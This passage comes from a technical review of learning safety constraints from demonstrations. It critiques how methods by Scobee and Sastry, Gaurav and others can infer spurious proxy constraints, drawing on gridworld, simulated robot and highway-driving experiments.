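| 0 | 33% | 67% | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 87% |

Bringing the survival chance down to 5 per cent takes roughly 450 demonstrations when B loses 5 units, compared with 24 when it loses 2. Better demonstrators make the problem worse. A perfect one would never use B, so the harmless blue cell would never appear in the data.

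Now suppose that B's cell is grey, so that the only blue cell is the hazardous one. Both rules then delete only A, which removes 47 per cent of the probability. Any set of demonstrations is as likely under one rule as under the other, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Which rule the program reports may depend only on the order in which it checks them. Rules about the shadow and the water in the courtyard are indistinguishable in the same way.

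### The 9-by-9 grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a grid of 81 cells, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The simulated demonstrator could move in eight directions and received a higher reward for shorter paths. Some cells produced a green feature and others a blue one. The true world contained state, action and feature constraints. The learner received 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1.

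The program correctly selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then a state constraint. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A demonstrator heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations gave little evidence of a ban.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, repeating each setting with ten fresh sets of demonstrations. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of selected constraints that were not true constraints. The rate rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely even though many selected constraints were false. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the constraints are right.

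The formulas above account for both trends. Suppose the program has found all the true constraints and is considering a false one that only just clears the threshold d. If demonstrators behave as the model predicts, all N demonstrations will comply with it by chance with probability e^(−dN). At a threshold of 0.1, that probability is 37 per cent for ten demonstrations and about 0.005 per cent for 100. At a threshold of 0.01, it is 90 per cent for ten and 37 per cent for 100. A real grid offers many false candidates, so even a modest chance of accepting each one can produce several false constraints.

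This result is reassuring about chance errors but less informative about causal confusion, because the experiment was not designed to pair a harmless colour with a hazard. The false-positive rate also does not distinguish a colour that is a proxy for a hazard from a cell that nobody happened to visit.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings, shared by other researchers, of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and used recordings of people walking without the obstacle to learn a nominal reward based on distance. The learner then had to infer what had changed. It considered only state constraints, because Scobee and Sastry gave it no other features of the room.

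The program found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered, but those made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry call these three selections spurious and warn that lowering the threshold, which might capture the rest of the obstacle, could add more of them.

The three cells are false positives, but they are poor evidence of causal confusion. The learner received only positions, so it had no colour or lighting to confuse with the obstacle. It forbade cells where its model predicted people would walk but nobody did, which is closer to overfitting. If the model is right, the obstacle alone can't explain why people avoided those cells. The learner recalculates its predictions each time it forbids a cell, so once it has forbidden the obstacle, it no longer predicts that people will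 visit cells that are hard to reach without crossing it.

Chance could have produced the three errors. If each volunteer walked once, a harmless cell that just cleared the threshold would have been missed by all 16 walks about 20 per cent of the time, and the floor had many cells. Alternatively, the model of walking may have been wrong. It was based on an empty floor, and people may leave a margin around an obstacle or turn in smoother curves than the model predicts. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. More volunteers would remove the false cells if they were due to chance, but not if the model was wrong.

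McPherson and colleagues report a similar error in a simulated grid, where people's walking habits cannot be the cause. They gave their program 100 demonstrations in a world where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a different, random direction. The first five constraints it selected were true, but the sixth was a harmless cell on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The remaining true constraints lay outside that area. By then, each new constraint added much less to the likelihood than the first few had, so a stricter stopping rule might have prevented the error.

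### Keeping rival constraints open

Scobee and Sastry's program returns one set of constraints and does not report how close the next-best set was. In the example with three routes, the margin was 53 to 47. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven methods. Six return a single answer in this way, and the other five keep a probability distribution over the possible constraints.

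Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) present a Bayesian method in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Such methods give each candidate constraint a probability before seeing any data, called a prior, and update it with each demonstration. If the rule against the cell and the rule against blue start at 50 per cent each, ten demonstrations that all use C raise the probability of the rule against blue to 78 per cent, and twenty raise it to 93 per cent. One demonstration through B reduces it to zero. Until such a demonstration appears, a cautious designer can at least see that the rule against the cell is still possible.

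Scobee and Sastry use a prior that makes all candidates equally plausible. A designer who knows that floor colour rarely affects safety could instead make the rule against blue twenty times less plausible in advance than the rule against the cell. After the same ten demonstrations through C, the rule against the cell would then still be about five or six times as probable as the rule against blue.

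*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) updates the probabilities differently. Its method finds every constraint, within a chosen family of shapes, under which the demonstrations would be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. Constraints that fail this test get a probability of zero, and the rest keep their original proportions. Under this update, demonstrations through C would not raise the probability of blue above that of the cell. Broad rules gain no probability from ruling out harmless routes, but the update also doesn't use how often demonstrators take each route.

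The robot can then plan without settling on one constraint. Chou and colleagues' 2020 planner looks for a route that is safe with a chosen probability, given all the constraints that remain possible. Suppose a robot trained in the courtyard gives equal probability to a rule against water and a rule against shadow. If it must be 90 per cent sure of safety, it will avoid both a sunlit puddle and a dry patch of shade. The detour round the shade is unnecessary, but a robot that had settled on shadow alone would not avoid the puddle. The method also updates the probabilities when the robot senses a constraint on the way, so the robot could eventually discover that dry shade is harmless.

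### What a confidence level measures

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, and their program looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory, a neural network estimates the probability of safety as a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The program compares the trajectory with every demonstration and treats the results as fractional counts for and against safety. At 90 per cent confidence, it uses the value that the true probability of safety has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding, instead of the average.

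That cautious value is 0.79 with the equivalent of nine counts for safety and none against, and rises to 0.98 with 99 for and still none against. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. If the resulting policy still earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

They tested this on simulated robots. On a two-legged walker with 150 demonstrations, they tried confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and lower rewards, and the violation rate stayed within the allowed limit at every level. At 80 per cent confidence, more demonstrations brought higher rewards, as intended.

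None of this reveals an incidental feature that accompanies the hazard in every recording. A rule against both water and shade is stricter than a rule against water, so it satisfies the guarantee while still penalizing shade. A rule against shade alone does not satisfy the guarantee, but it behaves like the true rule wherever water and shade coincide. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues measured violations in the environments where they had trained the robots, and such a test would find no violations in the courtyard. They also checked the program's probabilities against 500 trajectories, half of them safe, and found the probabilities better calibrated than a rival method's in four of five environments. A rule against shade would also pass that check if every unsafe trajectory crossed shade and every safe one avoided it.

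The confidence level accounts only for uncertainty from having too few demonstrations, which shrinks as demonstrations are added, whether or not the learner has found the right feature. A full distribution over constraints is more informative if the hazard is among the candidates. Water and shadow would then stay at 50 per cent each after a thousand recordings, and a designer could see the tie by looking at the distribution, but would miss it by asking only whether a given route through the courtyard was safe, because both rules give the same answer and the learner would report it with confidence.

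If the robot cannot sense water, its results no longer show the tie. Take the version of the three-route example where only the hazardous cell is blue, and suppose the learner considers only a rule against blue and no rule at all, with equal priors. After ten demonstrations that avoid A, the probability of the rule against blue is 99.8 per cent. The calculation is correct for these two options, but the result does not show that the true cause is missing from them.

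Other kinds of evidence can distinguish rival constraints if the world contains a case on which they disagree. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask users to rank groups of demonstrations that break the constraints to different degrees. If a user ranked a walk through dry shade alongside the safest ones, that would be strong evidence against the rule about shadow. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses uncertainty about the constraint to request the most informative demonstrations. Demonstrations of several tasks can also narrow the candidates, as Kim and colleagues showed. In the courtyard, however, no walk can distinguish the two rules until someone lights the wet ground with a lamp or pours water on ground in the sun.

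## Simulated robots given irrelevant inputs

The gridworld learners chose among cells, moves and a couple of colours. A robot produces dozens of numbers at every step, and most of them may be irrelevant to the rule. In the doctoral thesis *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) gave a constraint learner all of these numbers to see what it would infer. The experiment therefore concerns inferred constraints rather than copied policies or learned rewards.

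The thesis uses two robots in a physics simulator, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each must stay in the region z ≥ −1, where z is its position along a track. Gaurav adapted the task from Anwar and colleagues and moved the boundary from −3 to −1 to make it harder. The true rule depends only on z, but HalfCheetah has 24 inputs (18 for its state and six for its action) and Ant has 121 (113 for its state and eight for its action).

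### The rule learned from every input

Gaurav's learner alternates between training a policy and adjusting the constraint, as in the courtyard example. Each adjustment raises the cost of what its policies have done so far while keeping the demonstrators' average total cost within a fixed budget. The constraint is a neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a perfect constraint would be a step, with a cost of 1 behind the line and 0 in front of it. In earlier experiments in the thesis, where z was the only input, the learned constraints came close to this step, with mean squared errors of 0.05 for HalfCheetah and 0.07 for Ant. With every input included, the learned constraint did not resemble the step for either robot.

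Gaurav uses the term "alternative constraint" for one that looks wrong but still produces the right behaviour. To rule this out, Gaurav measured how far the robots' behaviour differed from the demonstrators' by dividing the track into short intervals and counting how often the robot and the demonstrator occupied each one. The score is how much the robot's counts would have to shift along the track to match the demonstrator's. Lower scores are better, and the thesis gives them with standard errors. The last column here is calculated from those errors and assumes the runs were independent.

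| | z only | All inputs | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.43 ± 0.70 | 5.20 ± 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Ant | 2.49 ± 0.33 | 2.95 ± 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Gaurav concludes that the extra inputs made the policies worse, and that the learner had therefore not found an alternative constraint. The scores are too noisy to support this. Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors, and researchers usually look for a gap about twice its standard error. If the extra inputs made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about a third of the time for HalfCheetah and more than half the time for Ant.

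Scores vary even more across the thesis. In an earlier chapter, the same kind of learner with z as its only input scored 10.16 on HalfCheetah and 6.84 on Ant, both worse than the all-input scores in the table. The settings may have differed, but with this much variation, we can conclude little from a gap of 1.77 or 0.46.

The score also measures only position, so a robot that needlessly avoided some posture would lose points only if this changed where it went. A good behavioural match does not prove that the constraint is right either. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, three of the four methods tested on small grids produced policies that matched the expert's well, although the constraints they inferred differed greatly from the true ones and were mostly too large. The misshapen curves are therefore better evidence of a faulty constraint than the scores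 are.

### Overfitting or confusion

Gaurav blames overfitting, arguing that there are too few demonstrations for so many inputs. Gaurav expects that a learner with unlimited demonstrations would find either the true rule or an alternative that produces the same behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not vary the number of demonstrations, which would be the obvious test.

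Causal confusion could also distort the curve. According to the benchmark's paper, the forbidden region is behind the robots because HalfCheetah and Ant run backwards more easily than forwards. A policy that doesn't know the rule will tend to run backwards and cross the line, while the demonstrators mostly run forwards. Backward motion accompanies nearly every crossing, so a network could penalize it instead of position, even though the rule allows a robot at z = 10 to walk back to z = 5.

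To show that this had happened, a researcher would have to reverse the direction of motion in the network's input while holding z fixed, and find that the penalty changed. The demonstrator's rule is already known to depend only on z, because Gaurav wrote it. Repeating the training with new and larger sets of demonstrations would help distinguish confusion from overfitting. A penalty caused by overfitting should fall on different inputs in different runs and shrink as the data grow, whereas one caused by confusion should keep falling on backward motion.

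The last test would be a task that breaks the correlation, such as walking from z = 10 to z = 5. Dai and colleagues use a linear model of a copied policy to show that wrongly learned weights do harm only once the correlations in the training data change. Gaurav scored the robots on the same task the demonstrators had performed, where a confused constraint could have worked well. So even if the higher scores for all inputs were real, they would suggest overfitting or difficulty in training more than causal confusion.

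*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that does break the correlation, though for a policy learned from rewards. The task is CartPole, in which a program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. During training, some extra inputs gave hints about the best action, and for the test the researchers replaced them with noise. A standard policy had come to rely on the hints and did worse without them. A policy given only the genuine inputs avoided the problem, but the researchers had to know in advance which inputs those were. The same design would work for constraints, but the thesis has no equivalent test.

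### Choosing inputs without labels

Gaurav's remedy is to choose a small set of inputs before learning the constraint. Using fewer inputs can also help in reward learning. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) reports that selecting features automatically raised the average CartPole score from 115 to 455.

Standard methods for selecting inputs come from classification, where every example already has a label. Many use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They first pick the input that gives the most information about the label, then add others that give further information about it. In constraint learning, the label would be the cost of each state and action, which the program has yet to learn.

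One workaround is to label the demonstrators' data 0 and the data from a reward-seeking policy 1. If each dataset holds 50 recordings of 500 steps, labelling whole datasets gives two examples, labelling recordings gives 100, and labelling individual steps gives 50,000. Gaurav labels individual steps because the selection methods need many examples, but this makes most of the labels literally wrong. In the courtyard, for example, every dry, sunny step that the reward-seeking policy takes on its way to the puddle would be labelled forbidden.

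Gaurav instead compares the two datasets one input at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_E(x) be the share of the demonstrators' steps on which an input is at or below x, and F_N(x) the same share for the policy's steps. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₓ |F_E(x) − F_N(x)|

If a fifth of the nominal policy's steps in the courtyard are on wet ground and none of the pedestrians' are, D for wetness is 0.2. The shadow covers the same ground, so D for shade is also 0.2. The method ranks inputs by how much they differ between the datasets, and it shares the constraint function's weakness because that function responds to the same differences. *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem* (2017) defines this type of task as finding the features whose distributions do not match. A mismatch can be a cause of the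 detour or a by-product of it.

In the simpler version of the method, the program ranks all inputs from one comparison with the nominal policy. The other version puts constraint learning inside the selection:

1. Compare the demonstrators with the nominal policy and select the input with the largest mismatch.
2. Learn a constraint from the selected inputs only.
3. Train a new policy under that constraint and record its behaviour.
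4. Compare this behaviour with the demonstrations, add the input that now differs most, and return to step 2.

Once the constraint on z works, the new policy should stay in front of the line, as the demonstrators do. Inputs that differed from the demonstrations only because the nominal policy had crossed the line should then match them too, and drop down the ranking. This method requires a full run of constraint learning for every input added, so Gaurav used a single random seed for most of the tasks.

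The comparison with mutual-information methods is less one-sided than the thesis suggests. All four ranked the cart's position first on CartPole, and three ranked both relevant inputs at the top in a gridworld. Gaurav's method does better mainly on a simplified highway task.

### A copy of the cart's position

Inputs often overlap, and Gaurav notes that such overlap can lead to causal confusion. To test the method on an extreme case, Gaurav added an exact duplicate of the cart's position to CartPole, where the constraint depends on position. This brought the number of inputs to six. These are the ranks of the original and the copy in each of five runs:

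| Seed | One comparison: original, copy | With constraint learning: original, copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

With one comparison, the copy always came directly after the original, and the copy's median rank was second. With constraint learning in the loop, the copy's median rank fell to fourth. In three of the five runs, the program selected at least one other input between the original and the copy, as intended. The copy still came directly after the original with the second seed, and the original fell to fourth with the first seed.

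The original came before the copy in all ten runs. The two inputs have the same value at every step, so their distributions are identical and D is the same for both in every comparison. Gaurav can call the copy bogus only because Gaurav added it. Something outside the data must break the tie, such as the order in which the program stores its inputs. If the program picked the copy first, it would learn an equally good constraint from it, the new policy would match the demonstrators on both inputs, and the original would drop to fourth.

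An intervention would easily show whether the demonstrator is avoiding certain cart positions or certain values of the copy. If a researcher disconnected the copy from the cart and fed it random numbers, the demonstrator would keep avoiding the same positions. Ranking the existing recordings cannot replace this test.

In the courtyard, removing redundant inputs could even make the robot less safe. The learner in the first example at least assigned half the penalty to water, but if input selection keeps only shadow, the robot will drive through any puddle in the sun.

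The method does better when shadow and wetness do not overlap completely. Suppose the program selects shadow first, but the recordings include some sunlit puddles that pedestrians avoid. A policy that avoids only shadow will cross those puddles, so wetness will still differ between the datasets and the program can add it next. The program only adds inputs, so it will not remove shadow. The constraint learner would have to give shadow little weight without the program's help.

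### Where the true coordinate ranked

For the robots, Gaurav stopped each ranking once the program had selected z. A perfect method would select it first every time. The thesis reports these positions from five seeds, in ascending order:

| | Positions of z | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one comparison | 1, 1, 1, 3, 11 | 1 | 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah, with constraint learning | 1, 1, 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 2.4 |
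| Ant, one comparison | 3, 5, 6, 15, 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Ant, with constraint learning | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 6 |

Constraint learning in the loop lowers the means but leaves both medians unchanged. It does not explain the first places on HalfCheetah, because both versions choose the first input in the same way. On Ant, it avoids the worst results (15th and 21st), but the best position falls from third to fifth. Five seeds are too few to conclude much more.

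The Ant result is still informative about incidental features, because in every run at least two inputs that play no part in the rule ranked above the one that does. Gaurav suggests that the large number of inputs may be the cause. Another possibility is that the detour changes some inputs more than it changes position. A robot running backwards differs from one running forwards almost from the start, while both are still near the same point on the track. Neither explanation shows that a learned constraint would penalize those inputs, since the experiment ranked them without examining the cost each would receive.

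Gaurav also let the version with constraint learning run until the remaining mismatch was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.01). On CartPole it kept two of the five inputs, the cart's position and the pole's rotation speed. It kept six of 24 on HalfCheetah (F0, F6, F2, F1, F5 and F20) and four of 121 on Ant (F2, F12, F3 and F0). The numbering appears to start from zero, which makes F0 the z coordinate. Both robots' lists therefore include the right input, along with five irrelevant ones for HalfCheetah and three for Ant.

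Gaurav considers a few extra inputs acceptable as long as no relevant one is missing. That is reasonable for reducing overfitting, but each extra input can still receive a spurious penalty, and the thesis does not report how constraints learned from these subsets perform. In the five ranking runs for Ant, z never ranked higher than fifth with constraint learning, so a program that stopped after four inputs would have left it out. The learner would then have had only proxies to explain the demonstrations, like the courtyard robot that cannot sense water.

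The stopping rule itself is shaky. For samples of n and m steps and a significance level α, the test counts a mismatch as real when

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

With 25,000 steps in each dataset and α = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.015, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points is enough for the test to accept an input. But the formula assumes independent samples, and consecutive steps of a running robot are nearly identical. If each of the 50 recordings counted as one independent sample, the threshold would be about 0.33. The correct threshold is presumably between these two values, so 0.015 is too low and the test is likely to accept irrelevant inputs.

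Picking the largest mismatch and then testing it on the same data makes it more likely that an input is included by chance. If none of Ant's 121 inputs really differed and they were all independent, the largest mismatch would still pass a 1 per cent test about 70 per cent of the time. *More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection* (2019) develops tests that correct for this kind of selection. They would reduce chance inclusions, but an input that reliably accompanies the hazard would still pass.

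### Inspecting a learned constraint

A direct way to find a spurious penalty is to change one input to the trained network and see how its output changes. A partial-dependence plot does this for a range of values. For each value, the program substitutes it for that input in every recorded step, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the network's output. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes such plots for five simulated robots. Each plot appears beside a histogram of how often the robot visited each value, which helps readers see where the curve is based on little data.

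Gaurav's plots of the all-input constraints instead group the recorded steps by their actual value of z and average the cost within each group, so the other inputs change along with z. Suppose a network ignores position and assigns a cost of 1 to moving backward. Suppose also that a quarter of the recorded steps are behind the line and all of these move backward, while a tenth of the steps in front of the line do. A plot like Gaurav's would show a cost of 1 behind the line and 0.1 in front, which looks almost exactly like the true rule. A partial-dependence plot for z would be flat at about 0.33, because changing z alone doesn't affect this network's output.

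The researchers plotted the benchmark's results only for the input that the true rule uses, which the learners did not know. A clean step along that input shows that the network has learned to penalize the forbidden region. It doesn't rule out a further penalty on posture or speed, which would appear only in plots for those inputs. Plotting every input would take 24 plots for HalfCheetah and 121 for Ant, few enough for a person to look through.

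Some of the substituted combinations may be physically impossible, such as a robot far behind the line that has only ever run forwards, and the network's output for them may mean little. The plots also show only how the network responds, so in the courtyard someone would still have to switch on the lamp to see how pedestrians react.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) presents an alternative to plots, a method that expresses the constraint as a readable list of conditions on named features. A designer could notice a rule about shade and question it. The method also prunes the list, on the assumption that if a reward-seeking program often breaks a rule, the expert must have had a reason to obey it, so the rule should stay. It would keep a rule against entering shade, because the shortest way across the courtyard runs through the shadow.

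## Highway recordings: lane position and following distance

Researchers could score the simulated robots against a known rule because they had written it, but no one has written down the rules that motorway drivers actually follow. Drivers also choose their lane, speed and following distance together, so a learner can easily mistake a rule about one for a rule about another.

### Recorded traffic, trained drivers

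One source of such driving is highD, a collection of drone films of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 16.5 hours of traffic at six locations, with 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km of driving and 5,600 complete lane changes. The average vehicle therefore stays in view for about 400 m, or roughly 14 seconds at 30 m/s, and very few are recorded changing lanes. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) takes test scenarios for automated lane keeping from the same films. It describes roads around Cologne with two or three lanes in each direction and mostly fast traffic, including about 20,000 trucks. It also explains that drivers do not notice the drone, whereas a test car with conspicuous sensors on its roof could change how the people around it drive.

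*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the films into 3,041 scenarios for a driving task. In each run, a program controls one randomly chosen car while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The program must reach the car's destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. It receives 76 inputs, including the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles. One version of the task forbids speeds above 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other forbids coming within 20 m of another car.

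The films supply the traffic, but the demonstrations from which constraints are inferred come from a program that the designers trained under each chosen rule. The designers could not have checked a constraint inferred from human drivers, because the rules those drivers obey are unknown.

The designers tested four learners. One subtracts the learned cost from the reward as a penalty, one is a plain classifier, one is Anwar and colleagues' method, and one learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives the share of test drives that broke the true rule and the average reward earned without breaking it.

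| | Speed rule: violations | Speed rule: reward | Distance rule: violations | Distance rule: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The penalty method broke the rules least often, but its cars left the road far more often than the others did, and a car that has left the road has little chance to speed. The other three methods' rewards differ by a few units at most, with standard deviations of 10 to 12. When the designers imposed both rules together, rewards fell considerably and violation rates hardly changed.

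These scores provide little evidence about spurious constraints, because the rewards are too noisy to reveal the modest loss a needless penalty would cause. The benchmark's partial-dependence plots could show such a penalty directly, but they cover the simulated robots and not the highway.

### Were the true rules arbitrary?

Baert and colleagues tested their method on the same highway task and found that it did much better than three competing methods. But they object that the benchmark's designers chose the true constraints arbitrarily. In some scenarios the car already breaks the rule at the start, so no method can eliminate violations, and neither can the demonstrator trained with the true rule.

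The designers chose their thresholds more to make the experiment work than to reflect road safety. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to the limits in most countries, but each simulated car starts at the speed of the recorded one, and many of the recorded drivers were already going faster than that. They also tried minimum following distances of 40 and 60 m. The larger distance matches the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, given the recordings' average speed of about 30 m/s. At both distances, the trained demonstrator often drove off the road to keep its distance. It could stay on the road with a 20 m minimum, which is a gap of only two-thirds of a second at 30 m/s.

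The objection affects how to read the violation rates. If, for example, 10 per cent of scenarios start above the speed limit, a learner that recovers the rule perfectly will still break it in 10 per cent of its drives, and one that scores 24 per cent is responsible for only 14 points of that. A reader who doesn't know the share of scenarios that start above the limit can compare the methods with each other but cannot tell how far any of them is from the right constraint.

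Runs that start out already breaking the rule could also produce a spurious constraint. The designers kept only demonstrations that never broke the rule, so no demonstration of the speed rule begins above 40 m/s. The learner's own runs can begin above that speed because the simulator picks scenarios at random. Anything that tends to occur with a fast start, such as an empty road ahead, will then be more common in the learner's runs than in the demonstrations. The learner could therefore assign cost to empty road, and readers could not detect this from the published scores.

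### A penalty for falling too far behind

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) used the recorded drivers as demonstrators. They took about 100 trajectories from one highD scenario to learn what following distance the drivers kept. Their constraint function received only the car's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the vehicle in front, so it could not penalize a lane or a lighting condition.

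Gaurav and colleagues compared three learners: their own, Anwar and colleagues' method, and an adaptation of generative adversarial imitation learning. All three learned that a faster car must keep a larger following distance. At 20 m/s the required distance was about 60 to 80 m, a time gap of 3 to 4 seconds. Near 40 m/s, Gaurav and colleagues' method required 125 to 150 m, and the other two required 160 to 180 m, a time gap of 4 to 4.5 seconds.

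These gaps are much longer than the advised two seconds, and at 40 m/s they are at least six times the 20 m that the benchmark sets for the same motorways. Neither the learned gap nor the benchmark's is the drivers' true rule. The learned gap may be too strict, because drivers have other reasons to stay well back. When traffic is light, cars go faster and are further apart, so distance would grow with speed even among drivers who paid no attention to the car in front. Comparing the drivers with a policy that meets the same traffic removes part of this effect, but not the part due to drivers who are content with their speed and do not want to catch up.

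Unlike Gaurav and colleagues' own method, Anwar and colleagues' method and the adversarial method also assigned a high cost to some very large gaps, as if it were dangerous to be too far from the car in front.

A constraint against very large gaps is almost certainly spurious as a safety rule. Such gaps are rare on a busy motorway because other cars move into them or drivers catch up with slower vehicles, not because they are dangerous. But if a policy in training drives too slowly and drops back, it leaves large gaps more often than the drivers do, and the learner penalizes them more heavily. The recordings also contain few examples that could correct the mistake, because a gap is only visible while both cars are in the picture. On a 400 m stretch, a car following 150 m behind another shares the picture with it for only the first 250 m.

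This is a borderline case of causal confusion. The learner used the right property, distance, but treated large gaps as forbidden because it had seldom seen drivers leave them. The cause may be thin data rather than a misleading correlation. Since the true rule is unknown, the drivers could also really have been avoiding large gaps, for example so as not to hold up the traffic behind them. That would be courtesy, though, and a car that treated it as a safety constraint would speed up towards the vehicle in front whenever the gap grew too wide.

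### Why a budget for the demonstrators helps

Gaurav and colleagues suggest that their method avoided the error because it explicitly keeps the cost of the demonstrations low. When the method adjusts the constraint c, it minimizes

L(c) = −J(π_mix, c) + λ × max(0, J(π_E, c) − α)

J is again the expected total cost, π_mix is a weighted mixture of the policies trained so far, and π_E is the demonstrators' behaviour. The second term becomes a penalty only when the demonstrators' average cost exceeds the budget α. In the highway study, α was 0.1 and λ was 15. A step can cost at most 1, so if we ignore the discount on later steps, a budget of 0.1 allows ten fully forbidden steps in total across a hundred drivers.

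Suppose a drive lasts 300 steps, and recorded drivers spend 2 per cent of them (six steps) at very large gaps, while the learner's policies spend 10 per cent (30 steps) there. A learner that weights both sets equally will raise the cost of large gaps, because 30 is more than six. Under the formula, each of the drivers' six steps counts fifteen times once the budget is exceeded. That makes 90 against the policies' 30, so the learner lowers the cost again. It settles where the six steps have a total cost of 0.1, or about 0.017 each.

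The protection depends on drivers leaving such gaps. If they did so in only half a per cent of their steps, the comparison would be 22.5 against 30, and the cost would rise despite the penalty. If they never did so, the second term would not limit the cost. The same is true in the courtyard, where no pedestrian ever steps into the shade, so a rule against shade uses none of the budget.

Another part of the method may have the opposite effect. Gaurav and colleagues fit a statistical model to the drivers' states and actions, then give more weight to policy trajectories with many steps that are unlikely under the model, to stop the learner from penalizing behaviour that resembles the drivers'. But if few drivers leave a large gap, a harmless one is also unlikely under the model, so a trajectory with many such gaps gains weight.

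Gaurav and colleagues offer the budget only as a possible explanation. They also trained the two rival methods for 400,000 simulated steps on the highway, compared with two million on the gridworlds and CartPole, because the highway simulation was computationally demanding. Some of the high cost at large gaps may be due to this incomplete training. Rerunning their own method without the budget term would have been a better test.

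### Lateral position at the top of the list

The distance study avoided confusion between lanes and speeds by giving the constraint only two inputs. In the thesis, Gaurav also tested automatic input selection on the highway recordings. This test provides only indirect evidence about inferred constraints, because it concerns which inputs a constraint learner would receive.

A simplified version of the highway task has five inputs: the gap to the car in front, speed, acceleration, position along the road and lateral position (how far across the road the car is). Gaurav stipulated that the first three are relevant. The table gives the input rankings from four standard methods based on mutual information, then those from the two versions of Gaurav's method. That method compares each input's distribution in the demonstrations with its distribution in a policy's driving.

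| Method | Order of selection |
|---|---|
| Conditional infomax feature extraction | lateral position, gap, acceleration, speed, position along road |
| Double input symmetrical relevance | lateral position, acceleration, speed, position along road, gap |
| Conditional mutual information maximization | acceleration, lateral position, gap, speed, position along road |
| Maximum relevance minimum redundancy | acceleration, speed, position along road, gap, lateral position |
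| Gaurav, one comparison | speed, acceleration, gap, lateral position, position along road |
| Gaurav, with constraint learning | speed, acceleration, gap, position along road, lateral position |

Two of the four standard methods ranked lateral position first, and all four ranked at least one irrelevant input above a relevant one. Both versions of Gaurav's method ranked the three relevant inputs highest. But when the version with constraint learning used its own stopping rule, it kept all five inputs, so lateral position remained in the constraint despite the good ranking.

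The full version of the task has 16 inputs, and Gaurav counted five as relevant: the gap, a processed version of the gap, speed, and two acceleration values. One comparison with the nominal policy ranked these five highest. Adding constraint learning made the ranking worse, with lateral position third, ahead of speed, and position along the road fifth. The program stopped after seven inputs, which included all five relevant ones and both position coordinates. Each ranking comes from a single training run, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

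### How a lane stands in for speed

A program can infer a car's lane from its lateral position, and much about speed and traffic from the lane. Drivers in Germany must generally keep right except to overtake, so trucks and slower cars fill the right-hand lane and faster cars use the left. Like the dashboard indicator, the lane is partly a result of what the driver has already decided, since someone who wants to go faster moves left.

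Lateral position can differ between two sets of recordings even if no car in either set changes lanes. For example, equal numbers of drivers might cover a 400 m stretch in two lanes, at 25 m/s on the right and 40 m/s on the left. A driver on the right takes 16 seconds and one on the left takes 10, so 62 per cent of the recorded time steps come from the right-hand lane. If a nominal policy starts from the same positions but drives at 40 m/s in both lanes, only 50 per cent of its time steps come from the right. The distributions of lateral position then differ by 12 percentage points, although the only difference in driving is speed.

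Constraint learning should remove this difference once the policy obeys a good speed constraint. In practice, the learned policies did not drive much like the recorded drivers. Gaurav reports that, in another experiment on highD, the policies' speeds and gaps were closer to each other's than to the drivers'. As long as the policy drives too fast or too slow, lateral position will still seem relevant.

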